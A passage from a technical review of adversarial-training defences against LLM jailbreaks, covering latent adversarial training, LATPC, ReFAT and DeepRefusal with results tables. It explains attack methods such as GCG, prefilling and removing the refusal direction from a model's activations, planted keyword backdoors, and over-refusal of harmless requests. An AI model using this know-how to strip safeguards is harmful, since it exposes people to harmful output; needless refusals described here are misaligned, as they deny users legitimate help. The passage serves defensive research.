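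The regulariser changed the embedding matrices in the intended direction, although Fu and Wang concede that the singular values may not have moved far enough. When they varied its coefficient between 0.2 and 1.0, GCG's success rate mostly changed little. It stayed between 14.2% and 18.8% on Qwen, and between 12% and 17% on Vicuna except for a jump to 30% at 0.6. Fu and Wang suspect the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales gradients and could cancel out a change in the coefficient. But AdamW rescales the total gradient for each weight, not each term of the loss, so this explanation works only if the regulariser supplied most of the embedding adapter's gradient at every setting they tried.

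Fu and Wang do not report the obvious control, ER-CAT with the coefficient set to zero, which is plain CAT with an adversarial weight of 0.1.

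## Training against perturbed hidden activations

CAT perturbs a request before the first layer processes it. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead perturbs the residual stream at one or more chosen depths. The residual stream is the running vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. As in CAT, the attacker searches by projected gradient descent inside a radius, and the defender trains the model to answer safely under the perturbation.

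### Untargeted LAT

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) sought a defence against failures that a model's developers had not found. The clearest example is a backdoor, where someone has trained the model to misbehave when a keyword unknown to the developers appears. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that triggers the failure, or a search that can find one. Casper and colleagues reasoned that a model's representations of text become more compact and abstract through its layers, so it may be easier to push the model into a bad internal state directly than to find text that does so.

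Split the network at one layer, so that $f_{\theta_1}$ computes the activations at that layer and $g_{\theta_2}$ computes the output from them. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_{\theta_2}(f_{\theta_1}(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big)$$

The only change from ordinary adversarial training is that $\delta_i$ is added to the activations instead of the input. The attack is untargeted, meaning that it raises the loss on the correct answer $y_i$ without pushing the model toward any particular alternative.

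Many activations within the attacker's reach don't correspond to any text. Casper and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a search over a larger set can cover failures that a search over known inputs would miss. It is also a risk, because the model may be trained to handle activations that never occur. To reduce this risk, they clipped the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest values in the current batch. They did not expect a real attacker to have access to the activations, but perturbed them during training to make the model robust to unfamiliar inputs.

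Their largest test used Llama-2-7B-Chat. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples and planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that made the model output a nonsense string. Then they fine-tuned it on desirable examples alone while perturbing the hidden activations at layer 4 of 32, and compared the result with runs that perturbed the embeddings or added random noise. They judged success by the model's loss on the unwanted text.

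With examples from BeaverTails, a dataset of harmless and harmful answers, LAT made the model forget harmful text better than training against embedding attacks did. With a preference dataset from Anthropic, the two methods barely differed in how well they did this. LAT removed backdoors better than training against embedding attacks in the Anthropic runs but worse in the BeaverTails runs, although the backdoors were the same. Under some settings, every kind of training, including LAT, further entrenched a backdoor.

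The evidence for untargeted LAT in chat models was mixed, and Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They found LAT harder to configure than embedding attacks. It is sensitive to the choice of layer, and distances in activation space have no obvious meaning, so there is no principled way to set the perturbation radius. They suggested targeted attacks as the next step.

### Targeted LAT

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the attacker a goal. Each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. Write $P_\delta(\cdot)$ for the probability that the model gives an answer to $x$ when the attacker has added $\delta$ to its activations. The attacker minimises

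$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P_\delta(\hat{y}) \;-\; \log\big(1-P_\delta(y)\big)$$

and the defender then minimises the same formula with the two answers swapped:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P_\delta(y) \;-\; \log\big(1-P_\delta(\hat{y})\big)$$

The attacker therefore pushes the model towards one particular harmful answer and away from the refusal, and the defender does the reverse. The defender's loss term for moving away from the harmful answer is the one R2D2 uses. As written, the term applies to the probability of the whole answer, so it would have almost no effect on a long answer, whose probability is already close to zero. It has an effect if the trainer applies it token by token, which is how Sheshadri and colleagues write the equivalent loss in their experiments on removing knowledge from models.

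Xhonneux and colleagues had not been able to combine this away loss with embedding attacks and keep a useful model. Sheshadri and colleagues did combine them, as a baseline on Llama 2, and the resulting model complied with 94.4% of harmless requests, against 97.6% for the original. Among other differences, CAT trains on a single fixed refusal sentence, while Sheshadri and colleagues used refusals that varied by request. Llama-2-7B-Chat, instructed to refuse, wrote these refusals, Mistral 7B wrote the harmful requests, and Zephyr 7B wrote the harmful answers.

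#### Where the attacker may act

The attacker perturbs only the token positions of the request, because the request is the only part that the training texts with the harmful answer and the refusal share. The attack uses only the harmful answer, while the defence also uses the refusal, which has different words and usually a different length. A perturbation fitted to the sixth token of the harmful answer would land on an unrelated word of the refusal, or past its end.

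Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and settled on four layers spread evenly through the network. For jailbreaks on the 32-layer Llama models, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. The attacker optimises all four perturbations together, but each has its own size limit, so the attacker cannot concentrate the whole attack in one layer. The effects accumulate because the perturbation at layer 8 changes what layers 9 to 16 compute before the next one is applied.

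#### Keeping ordinary answers intact

As in CAT, a third term covers harmless requests $x_u$ with no attacker present. Sheshadri and colleagues used two versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log P_\theta(y_u \mid x_u) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big[P_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x_u)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_u)\big]$$

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the answer in the dataset. The second penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's predictions have moved from those of the frozen original, $\theta^*$.

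Suppose the original model would open a reply with "Certainly" 60% of the time and the dataset's answer opens with "Yes". Fine-tuning pushes the model towards "Yes" even if its own answer was better. The KL penalty is zero as long as the model keeps its original probabilities and grows as they drift, so it limits change without teaching anything new. This helps when the model already answers better than the people or models that wrote the data. Sheshadri and colleagues suspected that this was why the penalty generally worked better for them. They used fine-tuning for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for Llama 3, both with UltraChat conversations. The penalty needs an extra pass through the original model, which trainers using an adapter can run by switching the adapter off, as in CAPO.

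### One round in numbers

Sheshadri and colleagues mention rank-64 adapters for some of their knowledge-removal runs but do not specify any for the jailbreak runs. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, re-implemented LAT as a baseline for their own defence and gave a complete set of training settings. They attach rank-64 adapters to the four attention matrices and to two of the three large matrices in each feed-forward block. For Llama-3.1-8B, this adds about 130 million trainable parameters, or 1.6% of the model.

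Take the request "Who is the murderer?", padded by the chat format to 20 tokens. One round goes as follows:

1. The trainer creates four arrays of perturbations, for the embeddings and for the residual stream at layers 8, 16 and 24. Each array covers 20 tokens of 4,096 numbers, so the attacker controls 327,680 numbers in all.

2. The attacker takes 16 steps of projected gradient descent with a step size of 0.001. Each step makes "The murderer is the gardener" more likely and the refusal less likely. If a perturbation grows longer than 6.0, the attacker shrinks it back. The adapter does not change during these steps.

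3. The trainer holds the perturbations fixed and updates the adapter four times with the AdamW optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.00008, to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely.

4. The next round begins with new requests and a new attack.

Sharing one attack among four updates saves compute, as LAT here needs four attack steps per update, compared with ten for CAT. However, the fourth update trains against an attack computed before the previous three updates changed the model.

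The limit of 6.0 may never take effect. Assogba and colleagues do not specify how the attack scales its steps. If it moves each number by at most the step size, as sign-based descent does, and starts from zero, then 16 steps move each number by at most 0.016. A vector of 4,096 such numbers has a length of at most 0.016 × 64, or about 1.0. The step size and number of steps would then determine the attack's strength, and raising the limit would do nothing. With raw gradients, the distance depends on how steep the loss is, so the limit could matter.

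### What LAT achieved

In the 2024 experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined refusal training with no attacker, training against CAT-style embedding attacks, and training against the latent attacks. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. The attack success rates come from the StrongREJECT grader.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
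|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling (%) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG (%) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus GCG (%) | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoPrompt, an older token search (%) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (%) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Harmful request, no attack (%) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU, a knowledge test (%) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Compliance with harmless requests (%) | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

The hardened model resisted every attack in the table better than the original did, although none of them appeared in training, and it lost 2.5 points on MMLU. Much of the gain comes from refusal training, which on its own cut the success rate of prefilling from 48.8% to 13.5% and that of GCG from 19.7% to 3.9%, with no loss on MMLU. PAIR is the only attack for which the adversary clearly mattered, since refusal training alone made the model slightly more vulnerable to it.

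The Llama 3 table has no run with only embedding attacks, so their effect can't be separated from that of the latent attacks. The Llama 2 experiments include such a run, and its attack success rates were already down to 4.3% for prefilling, 3.0% for PAIR and 1.9% for GCG. Adding latent attacks could therefore lower these rates by a few percentage points at most. Sheshadri and colleagues report that adding them gave the best average robustness, but differences this small could easily come from the grader's false positives.

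The grader affects the baselines too. Under HarmBench's judge, GCG attacks succeeded against the original Llama 3 model 59.6% of the time instead of 19.7%, and PAIR attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%. The ranking of the training methods stayed similar, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the grader.

LAT's advantage in compute is much clearer. On Llama 2, measured by passes through the network, the full method needed 9 times as much compute as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much, more than 700 times LAT's total. The gap in GPU-hours is much smaller, because the number of passes doesn't reflect how many a GPU can run at once. Every LAT run finished within 12 hours on a single A100 or H100 GPU.

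Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama 3 against an untargeted attacker, which was optimized only to prevent refusals. The resulting model was more capable than the one trained against the targeted attacker. It resisted most attacks about as well or slightly worse, but did much worse against prefilling and GCG. Training against the targeted attacker may have helped with these because both attacks aim at a specific compliant opening.

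Targeted LAT worked far better on backdoors than the earlier untargeted experiments would suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models with backdoors that made them help with harmful requests after a keyword. Without knowing the keywords, they trained each model to prefer harmless answers, with and without latent attacks, and scored the replies with a reward model that gives safer replies higher scores. With the keyword "SpyL4bb" in the prompt, the average score was −7.0 for the original model, −1.3 after ordinary preference training, and 2.8 after preference training with LAT. The latent attacks could apparently reproduce the keyword's effect even though the keyword was not used in training.

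The Llama 3 model remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. In manual testing, the team found that it answered a message that opened as a question about a history lesson and then asked how people make an improvised weapon.

The 2026 re-implementation shows how much LAT can degrade performance on untuned models and settings. Assogba and colleagues tested LAT against 12 jailbreak templates and rewriting methods. Their safety score is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT harmfulness score, so higher is better. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. Each cell gives the original model's score first and the LAT model's second.

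| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

Llama 3.1 became almost perfectly safe but nearly useless. A judge also rated the fluency of its replies to harmful requests at 31.6 out of 100, down from 99.8, so many of those replies were broken text instead of clean refusals. Qwen kept nearly all its abilities, but its safety improved much less. MMLU scores alone would not have shown most of the damage to the two Gemma models.

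These results probably reflect the recipe more than LAT in general. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable radius in every experiment, whereas Assogba and colleagues list one group of settings for all four models. Layers 8, 16 and 24 also fall at different relative depths in each model, since Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B has 42. The objective printed in the 2026 paper has no term for ordinary questions. Its away term is a plain log-probability with no floor, and the lack of a floor had wrecked helpfulness in early CAT runs. However, Assogba and colleagues state that they followed the original procedure, which has both safeguards, so the printed formula may be shorthand.

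### LATPC: a fixed perturbation and a correction at inference

LAT finds its perturbations by a fresh gradient search in every round. A cheaper option is to work out in advance which change to the activations stops a model from refusing. The refusal direction, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and on harmless requests, is the usual candidate, and refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) trains a model to refuse while that direction is missing. (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) examines how LAT itself alters this direction.)

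Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, proposed a variant called LATPC, which removes only part of the direction. Each training step samples 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, pairs them up, and subtracts the activations of each harmless request from those of its harmful partner, at the last token. This gives an average difference $\hat{D}_l$ at each layer $l$. LATPC then keeps the 30% of coordinates whose differences vary least from pair to pair, on the theory that a stable difference reflects harmfulness itself and not the topic of a particular request. With $M_l$ as the mask that selects them, the attack on a harmful request with activations $H_l$ is

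$$\hat{H}_l = H_l - 0.6\, M_l \odot \hat{D}_l$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The model learns to refuse under this perturbation and to answer ordinary requests without it. There is no away term. Only rank-64 adapters in a few layers change, which for Llama 3 and Mistral are layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, the same ones that Sheshadri and colleagues attacked. Other layers keep their original weights.

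Low variance is a questionable test of importance. A coordinate that hardly responds to harmfulness also varies little, and subtracting its tiny average difference has almost no effect. The mask may therefore select many irrelevant coordinates. Yi and colleagues found that robustness improved as they widened the mask, up to about 80% of the coordinates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a small subset is responsible for refusal.

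#### The correction

After this training, the model refused many harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. Yi and colleagues found that the activations of these requests had moved away from those of plainly harmless requests and towards those of harmful ones. LATPC's second part, post-aware calibration, moves these activations back at inference time.

At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a request is one of these harmless but alarming ones, $P = \mathrm{sigmoid}(W \cdot H + b)$. If $P$ is above a threshold $P_0$ close to zero, the correction shifts the activations along $W$ by the smallest amount that brings $P$ down to $P_0$:

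$$\tilde{H} = H + \delta\,\frac{W}{\|W\|}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mathrm{sigmoid}^{-1}(P_0) - W\cdot H - b}{\|W\|}$$

For example, if $P$ is 0.9, $P_0$ is 0.01 and $W$ has length 2, then $\delta = (-4.6 - 2.2)/2 = -3.4$. The activations move 3.4 units in the direction the classifier associates with harmless requests.

Yi and colleagues trained the classifiers only on harmless requests, some alarming and some plain. This training didn't teach them to leave harmful requests alone, and a harmful request may well look more like an alarming one than a plain one. If so, the correction pushes it towards the harmless side too. This seems to have happened on Mistral, where the correction cut over-refusal from 83.1% to 45.0% but raised the success rate of the strongest attack from 10.7% to 26.4%.

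#### Comparison with LAT and ReFAT

Yi and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using requests and the judge from HarmBench. "Adaptive" is an attack that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens. Over-refusal is the share of 130 alarming but harmless requests that the model refused. All figures are percentages.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Adaptive | Over-refusal |
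|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Untargeted LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

Targeted LAT beat LATPC on all three of these attacks. LATPC did better against GPTFuzzer, which succeeded 6.3% of the time against targeted LAT and never against LATPC. On two other sets of harmful requests, the average attack success rates were nearly the same, at 15.5% for LATPC and 16.8% for targeted LAT on AdvBench and 7.5% for both on JailbreakBench. The large gap between targeted and untargeted LAT on the adaptive attack agrees with the 2024 comparison, which a different team ran.

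LATPC's advantage is supposed to be fewer needless refusals, but the paper gives two different over-refusal rates for it on Llama 3. The rate is 26.2% in the main comparison and 36.2% in the ablation, and the calculations in the accompanying text use 36.2%. If 26.2% is right, LATPC refused fewer harmless requests than any other adversarial method in the main comparison. If 36.2% is right, it refused more than ReFAT, about as many as untargeted LAT, and noticeably fewer than targeted LAT.

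When the ablation removed the correction, the adaptive attack succeeded against the Llama 3 model 67.9% of the time and the model refused 52.3% of the harmless requests, both worse than with targeted LAT. The correction was meant to reduce refusals, but it also cut the attack's success rate to 13.8%, and Yi and colleagues do not explain why. The correction is code that runs alongside the model, so merging the adapter into the weights would leave it out, and anyone running the model themselves could switch it off.

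LATPC's results on other models varied widely. On Mistral 7B, it cut PAIR's success rate from 85.5% to 37.7%. On Qwen2 7B, it cut PAIR's success rate only from 84.2% to 73.6%, and the adaptive attack's from 88.7% to 79.2%. Yi and colleagues did not run either form of LAT on these models, so they compared the methods directly only on Llama 3.

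## Training against removal of the refusal direction

LATPC's fixed perturbation is a trimmed version of the refusal direction. ReFAT removes the whole direction from the activations during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Like LATPC, it needs no gradient search, so it takes little compute. It relies on the claim that very different jailbreaks succeed by weakening this one direction.

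### The direction and its removal

The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests through each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Write $h^{(l)}(x)$ for the residual stream at layer $l$ just before the model begins its reply to request $x$. The refusal direction at that layer is

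$$r^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h^{(l)}(x)$$

Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate at every layer and at several token positions. For each model they kept the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added. Removal is a projection. With $\hat{r} = r/\|r\|$, it replaces every activation $h$ by

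$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top h)$$

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, with a mean of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference between the means is $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along $\hat{r}$. Removal subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is the part of the activation at right angles to $\hat{r}$ and so has no component along it.

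Removing the direction at all layers and tokens nearly eliminated refusals and had little effect on general ability. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, against 79.9 before. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues caution that the name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect, and that the vector might represent "harm" or "danger", or something with no simple name.

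Anyone with a model's weights can remove the refusal direction to stop the model from refusing. The size of the drop in refusals also indicates how much the model's refusals depend on that one direction.

### What jailbreaks do to the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on the smallest Qwen chat model. On 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction to roughly the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction normally attend to the request, but they attended to the suffix when it was present.

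Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, extended this to four attacks (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a fixed set of human-written templates) and three models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B). For each attack, they calculated the average shift in activations across the successful jailbreak prompts. At all but the earliest layers, the shift pointed away from refusal much more consistently than chance would explain.

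They then repeated the successful jailbreaks while resetting the component along the refusal direction to its average value for the plain harmful requests. Most of the jailbreaks stopped working. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding the direction makes models refuse harmless requests too, so the reset might block a jailbreak that had worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues have a partial answer. They report that Llama 3 scored 7.07 on MT-Bench after the intervention, against 7.24 before, and a model that refused everything could not score that high. (Their table labels these rows as removal, while the text describes the reset.)

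They also claim that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could find. They ranked the direction against 99 random vectors, and directions from the last few layers came near the top. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, 99 random vectors are almost certain to miss every direction that matters. The gradient search that LAT uses would have been a fairer comparison.

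### One training step of ReFAT

ReFAT trains on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals, 5,000 ordinary conversations, and 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous. The method goes as follows:

1. Every four steps, the trainer runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the current model and recomputes the direction at each layer. The direction can move as the adapter changes, so an old copy might no longer be the right one.

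2. A coin flip decides whether the current batch trains under removal. Yu and colleagues tried probabilities from 25% to 100% and chose 50%.

3. If the flip says yes, the trainer takes the direction out of the harmful requests' activations at layers 8 to 32 for Llama and Mistral, or 7 to 28 for Gemma. The harmless requests keep their activations.

4. The optimiser updates the adapter to make the refusals and the ordinary answers more likely.

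With $p$ as the probability of removal, $H(x)$ as the activations and $R$ as the set of layer directions, the loss for a harmful request $x$ with refusal $y$ and an ordinary request $x_u$ with answer $y_u$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log f_\theta\big(y \mid x, H(x) - R\big) - (1-p)\log f_\theta\big(y \mid x, H(x)\big) - \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The loss has no "away" term, which would train the model against giving harmful answers, and no attacker is optimized to produce such answers, so the training data need not include any. After training, the model runs normally, with the refusal direction left in place.

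The adapters cover all the linear layers. Their rank is 128 for Llama and Mistral and 64 for Gemma, with $\alpha = 32$ and a learning rate of 0.00002. These adapters are large, and Mistral's has about 336 million parameters, twice as many as a rank-64 adapter on the same layers would have. Yu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data, because longer training caused overfitting and raised the average attack success rate.

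#### Where harmless requests sit

In Llama 3 8B, Yu and colleagues found that harmless requests do not have a component near zero along the refusal direction. In Gemma 2B, they lie noticeably closer to zero. In the two-number example, the harmless mean (1, 1) has a component of 1.4, so an activation with its component set to zero falls below even the harmless requests. Yu and colleagues saw performance degrade in early experiments that did this to Llama 3, and they suspect that the activations left the range the model is used to. Zeroing also need not stop the model from refusing. When they use removal as a test, they therefore add the harmless average back:

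$$h' = h - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^\top h) + \bar{r}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the example, the result is (1.64, 0.52), with a component of 1.4.

Their description of the training step is less clear. The printed loss subtracts the whole difference vector, which would move the request at (5, 5) to (2, 1) and the average harmful request onto the harmless mean. The surrounding text instead describes the projection without adding the average, a step Yu and colleagues left out because it slowed training and helped little.

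### Results

The table gives attack success rates in percent on 400 harmful requests, averaged over three judges. "Refusal training" uses the same data as ReFAT but does not remove the refusal direction during training.

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Templates | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | none | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
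| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | none | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral 7B | refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| Mistral 7B | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
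| Gemma 7B | none | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| Gemma 7B | refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| Gemma 7B | CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 |
| Gemma 7B | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

ReFAT leads in the last column, as expected, because it trains on removal of the refusal direction. The other four attacks are held out. Among them, ReFAT's clearest gain is against PAIR, where it beat every rival on all three models. Against GCG, ReFAT did slightly better than CAT on Mistral and Gemma, and slightly worse than both CAT and LAT on Llama 3. The comparison with LAT is only approximate, since Yu and colleagues tested a released LAT model instead of training one on their own data.

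ReFAT needs on average 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass per training step, while CAT and LAT need 11 of each and R2D2 needs 2,566 forward and six backward. Yu and colleagues say that R2D2 takes 1,700 times as much compute as ReFAT, and CAT and LAT ten times as much. The 1,700 figure counts only forward passes. Counting both kinds of pass, the ratios are about 1,000 for R2D2 and nine for CAT and LAT.

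With the refusal direction removed, the original Llama 3 often opened with a cheerful line and then gave the harmful answer. The ReFAT model still opened cheerfully but then declined, which suggests that its refusal extends past the first few tokens. The GCG prompts that did break the ReFAT model often made it reply in Italian or slangy English, unlike the standard English of the harmless requests that define the direction. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied text. ReFAT also did little against the adaptive attack in the LATPC comparison.

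### A direction fixed in advance

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, built a successor called DeepRefusal. They compute a single refusal direction once, from the original model, and never update it. During training, they select each layer with probability $p$, then remove the direction from each token in the selected layers with probability $p$, so at $p = 0.5$ they remove it from about a quarter of all layer and token positions. They also train on examples whose replies begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The adapter has rank 16, and training takes about 45 minutes on one A100.

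On Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 92.5% to 0.2%, of prefilling attacks from 86.8% to 0.4%, and of GCG from 24% to 2%. But removal still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama 2, and an attack that hides requests in code succeeded 73.5% of the time on Mistral.

Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does. The recomputed direction was unstable, and removing it jailbroke the resulting model on 75.8% of requests. But prefilling jailbroke the model on 76.2%, close to the 83.7% for a variant trained without the prefilled examples. The recomputed version may also have been trained without those examples, or may have failed for a reason unrelated to the direction.

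Results from their variant without prefilled examples are hard to reconcile with the theory behind ReFAT. The variant refused every request when the refusal direction was removed, yet GCG jailbroke it half the time and prefilling did so on 83.7% of requests. If jailbreaks worked only by weakening the refusal direction, a model that refuses without it should have resisted both attacks.

The share of activations from which the refusal direction is removed during training, $p$, also matters. This table shows results for Llama 3 models trained with different values of $p$. All figures are percentages, and over-refusal is the share of 200 harmless requests that sound alarming that the model refused.

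| $p$ | Direction removed | GCG | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 49.5 |

Resistance to removal appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, while over-refusal climbs fastest above 0.5. (The 3.3% for $p = 0.5$ does not match the 0.2% in the main results.)

Yu and colleagues' removal test was easier to withstand than Xie and colleagues'. Removing the refusal direction jailbroke the unprotected Llama 3 on 53.3% of requests in Yu and colleagues' test and 92.5% in Xie and colleagues'. The tests used different requests and judging, and they also removed the direction differently. Yu and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer and added back the average for harmless requests, whereas Xie and colleagues searched for the single most effective direction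 and removed it throughout the model. ReFAT's rate of 10.4% in Yu and colleagues' test might have been higher with Xie and colleagues' method. LAT offered little protection in either test, with rates of 45.0% and 91.0%.

### How training changes the direction

Because removal works as a measurement, researchers can follow a model's refusals through training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores the relative drop in refusals at successive checkpoints of models fine-tuned with LoRA:

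$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate with the direction removed}}{\text{ordinary refusal rate}}$$

A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests normally and 19% when the refusal direction is removed scores 0.8. This score is reliable only if the direction is estimated accurately. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can shift the layer and token position at which the direction appears. An estimate made before fine-tuning may therefore be inaccurate afterward.

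In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues studied how adversarial training affects refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared the released model with two further-trained versions, one trained against perturbed embeddings and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, they computed the difference in activations at layer 14, then found the main directions along which these differences varied. The two largest directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the LAT model, 54% in the released model and 49% in the embedding-trained one. LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the team had expected it to spread refusal out.

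They then removed directions and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. Each cell gives the percentage refused, so higher is better.

| Model | Own direction removed | Released model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Llama 2 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| With embedding attacks | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| With LAT | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more robust to refusal directions from other models but more vulnerable to its own. The second claim is shaky because the 95% confidence intervals for the LAT model (13.7 to 20.1) and the released model (16.9 to 23.9) overlap, and the 3.5-point gap could easily be chance.

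The result for the LAT model's direction is more solid. Removing that direction did more damage than removing the released model's own direction, and it lowered the embedding-trained model's score from 38.1% to 13.7%. The embedding-trained model had looked the most robust when tested with its own direction, so part of its apparent robustness must have come from a poor estimate of that direction. Testing a hardened model only with its own direction can therefore overstate its robustness. Xie and colleagues found a larger gap in a Llama 3 model trained with circuit breakers, where attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time when they removed the model's own direction and 48% of the time when they removed the original model's direction.

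Abbas and colleagues studied one model and one untargeted form of LAT, so their results may not carry over to the targeted, four-layer version.

### Repetitive refusals

Why should refusal collapse onto one direction in the first place? Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, traces it to the sameness of the refusals that models train on. When training makes a reply's first token $t$ more likely, the gradient on the last layer's activation is

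$$g = W p - w_t$$

where $w_t$ is the output vector for token $t$, $W$ holds the output vectors for all tokens, and $p$ is the model's current prediction. If every refusal begins with "I", the term $w_t$ is identical for every harmful request, and training pushes all of their activations much the same way.

Labunets measures this with the stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 1 when all the rows point in the same direction and grows as they spread out. For the matrix of first-token targets, it equals one divided by the frequency of the most common opening token, so four equally common openings give a stable rank of 4. If 96.1% of the refusals in Llama 2's training data opened with "I", as its replies do, the stable rank would be about 1.04.

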